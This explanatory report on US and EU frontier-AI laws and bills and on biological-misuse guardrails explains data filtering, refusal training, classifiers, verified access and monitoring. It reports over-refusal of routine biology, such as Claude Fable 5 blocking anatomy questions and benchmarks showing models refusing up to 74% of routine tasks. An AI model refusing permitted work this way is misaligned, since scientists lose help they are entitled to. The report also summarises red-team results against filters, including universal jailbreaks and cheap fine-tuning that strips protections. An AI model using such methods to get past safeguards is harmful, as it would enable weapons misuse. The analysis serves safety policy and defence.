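**How firm the duties are.** Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports that California's law took effect five months before OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The state laws face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a draft bill in Congress would suspend state rules on AI development for three years. The EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to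 evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they have signed the Code.

### Following a plan and having a good one

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. This makes the company's promises binding, but the law does not set thresholds or specify how well a guardrail must work. Suppose one developer promises to stop almost every weapons-related request and narrowly fails, while another promises only to review its guardrails once a year and does so. Only the first has failed to comply with its framework, even if its model is much safer.

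A duty of this kind gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the documents they write for regulators separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI (2026) describes its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a document about specific legal obligations. The separation has an ordinary explanation, since the laws define catastrophic risk differently from the companies, but regulators could still be left enforcing the less demanding document.

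A duty to make the plan good enough would cover the risk that remains after the company follows it. An early version of the RAISE Act contained a similar duty, which would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in New York, but legislators removed it. The AI Act goes further than requiring a published plan, because developers must also reduce risks, though that requirement is broadly worded. To meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI has written that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds the level OpenAI itself considers acceptable.

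California considered having outsiders check at least whether companies follow their plans. In June 2025, a report on AI policy that Newsom had commissioned after his 2024 veto proposed independent evaluations of models. Legislators added annual outside audits to SB 53 in July but removed them before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill in September. New York also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

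Critics object that disclosure without verification catches only egregious breaches. A regulator can see that a company has published no framework, but not that a promised guardrail is switched off for some of its users. For example, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, and Anthropic reported the lapse itself, as its policy requires. The disclosure rule therefore worked, but only because the company found the problem and was honest about it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, argued for outside evaluations on the ground that companies should not "grade their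 own homework".

Defenders of SB 53 reply that disclosure rules are politically achievable and adaptable. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. A framework that a company must review regularly can also change faster than a statute. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which guardrails will then be enough. If a developer cannot specify these, legislators would probably write detailed technical standards badly.

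This is a good argument against fixing the guardrails in a statute, but a weak one against outside audits, because an auditor can check a company against its current plan however often the plan changes. Illinois has also shown that a state can approve mandatory assessment. In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI now supports SB 315 and two California bills on outside assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

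Audits do not fix a weak plan, however. In Illinois, outside evaluators must report where a developer has failed to comply. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of its own policy, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe. A developer with low standards could pass either kind of audit. There is some evidence that standards are low. CSIS cites a rating by the organisation SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management.

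Someone other than the developer needs the authority to reject a plan that isn't good enough. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is adequate. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements. Both companies have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors, but their statements make it harder to argue that such a duty would be unworkable for the industry.

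## Bills and proposals that would require more

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 go further than current state laws, and some would let outsiders judge whether a developer's plan is good enough. The proposals differ in which developers and models they cover (the trigger), how safe a covered model must be (the standard), whether they count help an attacker could get without the model (the baseline) as part of the risk, and what evidence shows that a developer has met the standard (the proof). California's SB 53 has a precise trigger, but its standard is the company's own plan and its proof is mostly what the company publishes.

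The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day and lists no later action as of September. It had not become law by November.

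### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act applies to foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data and designed for many tasks, so the Act leaves out specialised biological design tools, however much computing power they use. How much a developer must do depends on its size, counted together with its affiliates.

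| Class | Size over the previous three years | Main duties that the bill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; regularly report the risks of models in internal use |
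| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed IVO assess whether its framework and guardrails are adequate |

Each class also has the duties of the classes above it in the table. The large class would include heavily funded companies whose sales are far below California's limit of $500 million a year. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would have only the lightest duties, although its models could be as dangerous as those of larger sellers.

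The bill would go partway toward ensuring that developers' frameworks are adequate as well as followed. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for all frameworks and review those requirements every year. Beyond those minimums, only very large developers would have an outsider judge whether their frameworks are adequate. At other large developers, the auditor would report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework.

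### Help that is "not publicly available"

The bill's duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Counting serious injuries matters especially for chemical attacks such as the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed far fewer than 50 people but hurt thousands. CSIS finds similarly high thresholds in all current American bills, while the EU also considers harms such as damage to infrastructure and the environment.

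One clause of the FRONTIER Act counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Another excludes any risk from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

A hypothetical case shows why the interpretation of these words matters. Suppose a man with no training asks a model to help him make a weapon. Everything he needs to know is scattered across forty library books, several of which contain errors. The model picks out the correct facts, puts them in order and answers his questions whenever he gets stuck.

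The developer could argue that this risk doesn't count because a patient reader could find every fact in the library. A regulator could reply that the library has no book like the guide the model produced, and that books don't answer questions. The regulator's reading seems better, since the first clause refers to "assistance" and the second to the form of the information. But the developer's is plausible enough that a court might have to decide.

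The choice would have large effects because novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained a great deal from models even though they could already search the web. If a developer could discount any help that draws on scattered public facts, the bill would leave out much of that gain.

If another company has released an open-weight model that would write the man the same guide, the exclusion does not help the first developer, because a foundation model is not an acceptable alternative source. But the first clause has no such limit, so the developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available. Every company could then cite its rivals' models to discount the danger of its own, and the baseline would rise with each release. Congress could prevent this by extending the words about foundation models to the first clause. It could also fix the baseline at a past date,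 as OpenAI does when it compares its models with the tools of 2021.

### Weighing benefits against risk

The FRONTIER Act sets a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" for very large developers. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model therefore passes when its expected benefit is greater than the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do.

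Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model easily meets the standard. Now suppose one more guardrail would cost $50 million and halve the chance of an attack. It would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, a hundred times its cost, but the standard would not require it. American negligence law often uses a different test, the Hand formula, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, as this guardrail does.

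The bill's standard also becomes easier to meet as models become more useful. If the same model were worth $1 trillion, it could pass with almost $1 trillion in expected harm. The result depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. An assessor who put the chance of an attack at 20% would fail the model that passed at 1%.

Some weighing of risks against benefits is unavoidable, since a rule that allowed no risk would ban every capable general-purpose model. Counting benefits also gives assessors a reason to object to guardrails that block routine biology questions and so make a model less useful to scientists. The better remedy would be to keep the weighing and also require developers to take any further precaution whose benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks.

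### When developers must produce proof

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a model, and to disclose how much they used outside testers. Large developers' frameworks would have to explain how a third party assesses whether their guardrails work. The bill would prohibit knowingly false statements in these reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers would not need approval to release a model. The government would have to intervene with an emergency order if it thought the danger was imminent.

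In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a computing threshold to undergo testing by the Energy Department before deploying a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress has not enacted the bill.

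The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or that evade human control. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright. It is not yet a bill before Congress. Testing before use could matter a great deal, because a company's staff may work with a model for months before the public can.

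The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes an even stricter plan. It would pause advanced AI development, so developers could not even build their next models until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing them.

Testing before release gives developers the results while they can still add guardrails or hold the model back. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. But a test is useful only if someone has decided what result is acceptable. If a law requires developers only to take a test, it may delay releases without adding much safety. If it requires them to pass, the tests must be good enough to justify stopping a release, and few biological tests and almost no chemical ones are that good. Because laboratory trials take too long, a rule of this kind would for now have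 to rely on computer-based tests and attempts to get past the guardrails.

### What the companies propose for themselves

*Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Its computing threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's and would cover more models. A developer with no AI revenue could still be covered because of its research spending.

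The developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The list omits chemical weapons, although Anthropic's own safety policy and the FRONTIER Act both cover them.

Anthropic's proposed standard would let a government agency act if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a developer's models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their guardrails in place. The standard does not weigh benefits against that risk. The evidence would be risk reports at least every six months, reports on important new models, and a published review by an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would state whether it disagreed with the company's overall assessment of risk. One safeguard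 Anthropic suggests would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the danger, which would make a cautious evaluator very important.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes a company spokesperson telling Politico that the draft "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework. But the draft turned several of the framework's open questions into weak rules. In June, Anthropic had suggested standards for evaluators and possibly licences. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal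 court. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic soon told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the draft put the June ideas into legal language and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company offering such a text as a starting point seems willing to accept a compromise on those terms. The criticism is fair, because legislators usually weaken a proposal and rarely make it stronger than its supporters ask.

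Anthropic has an interest in both documents. It already publishes a safety framework and risk reports, so the June duties would add less work for it than for a rival that publishes neither. The October draft would protect it from the government. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to limit what officials can do to it after the executive branch targeted it. Anthropic's fear of a hostile administration may be reasonable, but the same rule would also make it harder for a responsible administration to act against a careless developer.

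OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, third-party audits, and a safety condition for selling AI to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these duties depend on evaluation methods and other groundwork that do not yet exist. A law could require an audit before anyone had agreed on what the auditor should measure. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a single national rule rather than many state ones, and it would probably meet the condition on government sales more easily than a smaller competitor would.

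The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. This is a reason to look closely at the parts of a company's proposal that place no burden on that company, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

### Computing power or dangerous ability

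A computing threshold is easy to apply. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts and cannot lower that number by making the model perform badly on a test. A regulator can apply the threshold without handling dangerous material.

Computing power is a better measure of a model's cost than of its danger. Few models exceed 10²⁶ operations, so many of those that outscore virologists on written tests probably fall below the line. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because it would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and would require a review every two years of whether to raise it again. Yet the same provision requires a threshold that covers models that present catastrophic risk and accounts for more efficient methods. If a dangerous model could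 be trained with 10²⁵ operations, the official could meet that requirement only by lowering the threshold, which only Congress could do. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

A capability trigger applies to models with the dangerous abilities that people fear. But nobody knows whether a model has such an ability until someone tests it, so the rule still has to specify who must run the tests. Companies might also test less thoroughly if a high score brought new duties.

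In their 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the National Academies recommended a more gradual, "if-then" approach to biological AI. If researchers assemble a certain kind of dataset, the government should watch for the ability that the data might make possible, and if a model gains that ability, the government should watch for dangerous results. This advice was about government monitoring, but a law could define a developer's duty in the same way, as company safety frameworks already do with capability thresholds.

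An if-then rule lets a legislature act before the evidence is complete, because the expensive duties begin only when the danger appears. It also treats biology and chemistry separately, so strong evidence about one doesn't have to determine the rule for the other. But someone must define the condition precisely enough that two testers would agree on whether a model had met it, and companies' current thresholds are too vague for that.

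The two triggers work best together. Computing power or spending, which are known early, can determine who must test, and the test results can determine which guardrails the developer needs. An agency should be able to add smaller models when it has a specific reason to suspect them, as the EU's AI Office already can for general-purpose models. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose the capability thresholds in their frameworks, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

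Lawmakers can also choose between regulating models and regulating companies. Many of the relevant precautions apply across a company, such as protecting models from theft, controlling what staff can do with them and keeping guardrails switched on for every group of users. A company-wide duty also covers internal use and continues from one model version to the next. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and a duty that depends on revenue would not cover it. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by using computing power to identify the model and money to set the company's duties. Basing duties on money seems sensible for expensive precautions such as continuous outside assessment. It is harder to justify for basic tests of whether a model can help make weapons, because a pathogen made with a model's help is just as dangerous when the developer's sales are low.

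### Keeping or overriding state law

Developers object that fifty states could impose fifty different sets of rules. A federal law could replace those rules by preempting, or overriding, state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

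Preemption helped produce the bill but could also stop it from passing. The Institute for Law & AI says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill with preemption before Trahan agreed. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have limited the states for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date. Some Republicans oppose preemption too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

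For developers covered by existing state laws, the federal bill would be at least as strict in several respects. It would require a yearly outside audit, which California and New York do not, and would give developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. But it would stop states from going further. Massachusetts, for example, could not require evaluations every four months, while the federal bill would require an IVO's report only every six months.

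The bill's preemption clause is unclear about smaller and specialised models. It covers state rules on any "AI model", but the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. If a state required developers to test biological design tools, it could argue that the clause doesn't cover its rule, and a developer could argue that it does. If the developer won, neither the federal duties nor comparable state ones would apply to those tools. Congress could avoid this by preempting state rules only for the developers and models that the federal duties cover.

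In June, Anthropic proposed a stricter test, under which Congress should override state law only if the federal rules match or exceed the strongest measures in its framework. Anthropic's October draft would probably fail that test, because it would override similar state laws while leaving evaluators without licences or standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argues that a law that displaces many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology. The FRONTIER Act does better on this point, since the Under Secretary could update the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. But that power would not extend to developers below the computing threshold, and the states, which have written all the American laws in this area so far, would lose much of their ability to respond first.

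## The guardrails and what each one does

State laws and the bills in Congress mostly let developers choose their own guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, lists the options for biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse some requests. Once the model is finished, the developer can add automated filters, limit who gets access, and monitor accounts. It can also help defenders outside the company, such as firms that sell DNA.

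None of these is reliable alone, so developers combine them. A second guardrail helps most when it catches the requests that the first one misses. Suppose two guardrails each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one dangerous request in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Data filtering happens before training. The developer runs keyword searches and classifiers over the training documents and deletes material such as detailed instructions for engineering pathogens. A model cannot reveal facts it never learned, however someone words the request. But it may infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that it is hard to find all the dangerous material without removing knowledge that helps with vaccines.

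That loss affects every user. A developer can switch off a filter for a trusted vaccine laboratory, but it can't easily restore facts that the model never learned. It could train separate models for different fields, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but knows little about weapons, though building and maintaining several would cost more.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. The forum cautions that people may be able to reverse this with modest effort. It also lists the experimental idea of teaching the model plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures. This seems worse than having the model refuse, because a scientist who gets a false protocol may not find out until an experiment fails, whereas one who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

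### Training the model to refuse

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it to imitate sample answers to requests, including refusals. People, or another AI model using written principles, then compare the model's answers, and further training rewards the preferred kind. The trained model declines to help with weapons but still has the relevant knowledge. Further training can undo the refusals, which is one reason this layer protects open-weight models poorly. Users can also try a jailbreak, a request written to get past a model's guardrails.

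Refusal training can be weak on its own. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without filters blocked only 14% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts generated by the company. These included many of the most effective attacks Anthropic knew of, so the model would presumably refuse far more often if people asked for the same things plainly.

Refusal training delays scientists when the model misclassifies their work as dangerous. In practice, these delays are hard to distinguish from those caused by the filters, since a user may see only that the request failed.

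### Filters on questions and answers

A filter, or classifier, estimates how likely an exchange between a user and the model is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system stops the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. To train its filters, Anthropic starts with a written list of what it allows and forbids. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many sample requests and answers in different languages and styles, and the filters learn from these.

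The first version of these filters cut the success rate of the 10,000 jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 still succeeded. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

People can find attacks that a fixed set of test prompts misses, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the filters for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants succeeded, all in the last two days. One used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most or all questions in a field. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while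 a real attacker could learn this only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week.

The second version appeared in January 2026, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its two most important changes. First, the filter now checks each answer together with the question that produced it, because an answer can look harmless alone. Second, the system works in two stages. The first stage uses very little compute and covers every conversation by reading the model's internal calculations as it writes. Only suspicious conversations go on to the second stage, a filter that uses more compute, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The two stages also tend to catch different attacks, so the second adds protection.

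| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the filters | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts by human testers | 0.019 | 0.005 |

A weakness counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on a system of the older design. They made 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck.

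No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Paid testers also failed to find one for a slightly earlier two-stage version, but experts from outside the paid programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. How long a filter lasts therefore seems to depend on who attacks it.

Attacks that get past the guardrails may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that were effective against the older filters, and Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They caution that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

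A filter also protects only the conversations it runs on. Constantin reported that Anthropic's biological filters were off for some contractor chats.

### How much ordinary biology the filters stop

The 0.05% figure is a share of all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with biology. Biologists see a much higher rate, particularly when a developer restricts a broad range of topics. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of refusals, describes a choice between refusing whole categories of biology and allowing so much that the model may reveal dangerous details.

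According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, so that people with other questions could use the model while Anthropic refined the filter. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, Opus 5, so users still got an answer. In July, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reported that the model refused medical-exam questions on anatomy and physiology, and routine cases of inherited metabolic disease. The study could not establish whether the filter was responsible, but Anthropic's later account makes that likely.

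In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85% in its tests. The filter still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. It also blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Greater precision is hard because a drug developer and a poisoner might ask about the same substances. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

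Other companies' models have the same difficulty. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested a range of models on 107 biology tasks, some routine research and others constructed threats. Depending on the model and the software around it, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threats. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more threats, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). They were probably reacting to technical wording rather than the purpose of the request. The threats were written to look innocuous, so missing some of them is a less serious failure than it sounds. But making such a system stricter adds little safety, because it will mostly block more scientists.

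### False alarms for each attacker caught

Even an accurate filter stops far more scientists than attackers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a million people each ask one biology question, and one of them is malicious. A filter catches the malicious question and wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless ones. The number of harmless questions it stops is:

0.001 × 999,999 ≈ 1,000

The filter stops about 1,000 legitimate researchers for each malicious request it catches. Halving the false alarm rate would reduce that to about 500. If the filter caught only half the malicious requests, the number of false alarms per catch would double.

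This is acceptable if the thousand people flagged by mistake only get an answer from a slightly weaker model, because the same guardrail interrupts someone who might start an epidemic. Closing their accounts or reporting them to the police would be far too harsh, because one alarm is a good reason to withhold an answer but not to accuse anyone.

The example also shows that confirming a low false-alarm rate takes a large test. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a filter for genome-writing plans made with AI agents, and reports that it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. With so few plans, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million questions. The plans also followed fixed templates, so results might differ for plans in scientists' own words. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly stops fewer than one question in 1,000, a developer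 would need to test it on about 3,000 varied, harmless questions without a false alarm.

### Verified access for scientists

A developer can reduce false alarms by verifying some users and exempting them from the filter, which stays just as strict for everyone else. Suppose verified scientists send 900,000 of the million questions. The filter then checks only the other 100,000 and wrongly stops about 100 of them. It still checks the malicious question, unless the attacker has been verified too.

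In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed identity checks for access to particular abilities as experimental or merely proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic now both run such checks for biology. OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and to give a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that the standard guardrails can create "high friction" for some researchers. Members of Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program use models with more permissive biology filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs scientists who want that model's advanced abilities to the same programme.

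Verification takes time, requires scientists to give up some privacy, and favours people at established institutions. OpenAI's special programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, so an independent researcher or a small laboratory may find it hard to get in. Some scientists also had to wait for a programme to exist. In August 2026 Anthropic still limited most biologists and chemists to its Opus models, while it worked with the U.S. government on access to the more capable Mythos models and enrolled the first participants.

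Developers can also limit access more broadly, by widening access to a new model in stages or refusing service in certain countries. Country limits are crude because people can disguise their location and a list of sanctioned countries only roughly matches the actual threats. They also shut out honest scientists in those countries.

Verifying someone's identity does not show what they intend. In its September report on working scientists who had got around its biological guardrails, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It concluded that a filter cannot reliably judge intent in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The first conclusion is convincing, and the test results on routine biology support it. But if the people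 who cause concern are themselves scientists, a programme that checks only whether applicants work at a real laboratory would let some of them in. OpenAI's questions about purpose and institutional controls are therefore at least as important as proof of identity.

### Monitoring accounts

Filters mostly check one conversation at a time. Monitoring tracks what an account does over days or weeks, including how often it sets off the filters, and flags suspicious patterns for the developer's staff. The staff may decide that the activity is innocent, ban the account or inform the authorities. They can also use what they learn to improve the filters.

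Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of misuse than a single one, but a filter's errors tend to cluster on the same users. A virologist asks about viruses all day, and a filter that wrongly flags one question will probably flag the next. Two false alarms are therefore more likely than the one-in-a-million chance expected if the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless questions at random. Somebody who understands the biology has to look at the pattern before the company acts on it.

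Monitoring works poorly if a developer can't tell which accounts belong to the same person, and banned users may regain access. Anthropic found that one operator it had banned in May 2026 was back within days. Monitoring also takes away some of scientists' privacy, which matters especially to those with unpublished results or patient data.

Experts also disagree about whether developers should openly refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a refusal may prompt a malicious user to try approaches that are harder to detect, so monitoring could sometimes replace refusals. In one experimental version, the developer would secretly slow the model down or make its answers worse for a suspected attacker. But a developer that answers the most dangerous requests so that it can keep monitoring the user gives the help it was supposed to prevent. Secretly making the answers worse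 avoids that problem, but if false alarms are as common as in the example above, most of the people misled would be honest researchers.

### Helping defenders outside the company

A developer that finds misuse of its models can warn DNA suppliers, equipment sellers, governments and other AI companies about what it has seen. It can also help suppliers build better tools for checking orders and customers. The Frontier Model Forum thinks this matters more as models become cheaper to train, because another developer may soon reach the same level of ability and release a model with no guardrails. Suppliers' checks would still apply to customers who used that model, even though the first developer's filters would not.

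RAND takes a similar view in its threat assessment. Owens reports that its measures include restricting access to the materials for a weapon and preparing public health services well enough to make an attack less attractive. RAND also wants to protect the biological data that would be most useful to an attacker. Guerra, the assessment's lead author, suggests tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive datasets. This would slow some research, since biologists are used to sharing data freely. The open datasets also come largely from universities and research institutes that AI developers do not control.

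Sharing warnings is difficult because companies have to protect their users' privacy and their own commercial secrets, and they may not trust a competitor or a foreign government with details of a dangerous case. A law could require developers to report serious misuse to a single agency, so that they wouldn't have to decide case by case whom to tell. The agency would need staff who can recognise a real threat among many reports about ordinary science.

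## Open-weight models, biology tools and DNA suppliers

Filters and account monitoring work only when requests pass through the developer's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, and the developer has no account to watch or close. A licence could require users to keep the filter, but the developer would rarely learn of a breach. A duty to report incidents is also weaker, because a developer can report only the misuse it hears about.

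Refusals are fragile too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undo existing protections of this kind. Once a model is released, nobody could enforce a law requiring the developer to maintain its guardrails. Before release, though, the developer controls the training data and decides whether to release the model.

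### What removing training data achieves

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text filtered to remove biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. The stricter of the two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the removed topics but did just as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed topics, over ten times as much as models with other protections.

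The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions covered knowledge related to weapons rather than weapons themselves. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the protection would take less than $100 of computing if a suitable dataset were available.

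Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on biological design tools. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about those proteins, but they stayed about as good on other proteins. The loss grew with model size. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from being larger as the unfiltered models did (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). For other proteins, they gained 99% as much.

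However, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and further training on the missing proteins restored performance. The computing for this cost about $80, even for the largest model. Chan and colleagues describe a related weakness in ESM3, another protein model. Its developers had removed sensitive sequences from the training data, but testers still got the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts.

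The low price is a little misleading, since an attacker would also need machine-learning skills and the right data. Removing data is cheap and does little harm to other uses, so it seems reasonable to require developers of open-weight models to do it. But removing data doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

### The case for open models

Outside researchers can examine and alter an open-weight model without asking its developer. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study the effects of removing data. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. A hospital can run one on its own computers, keep patients' data there and keep using the model if a supplier withdraws its service.

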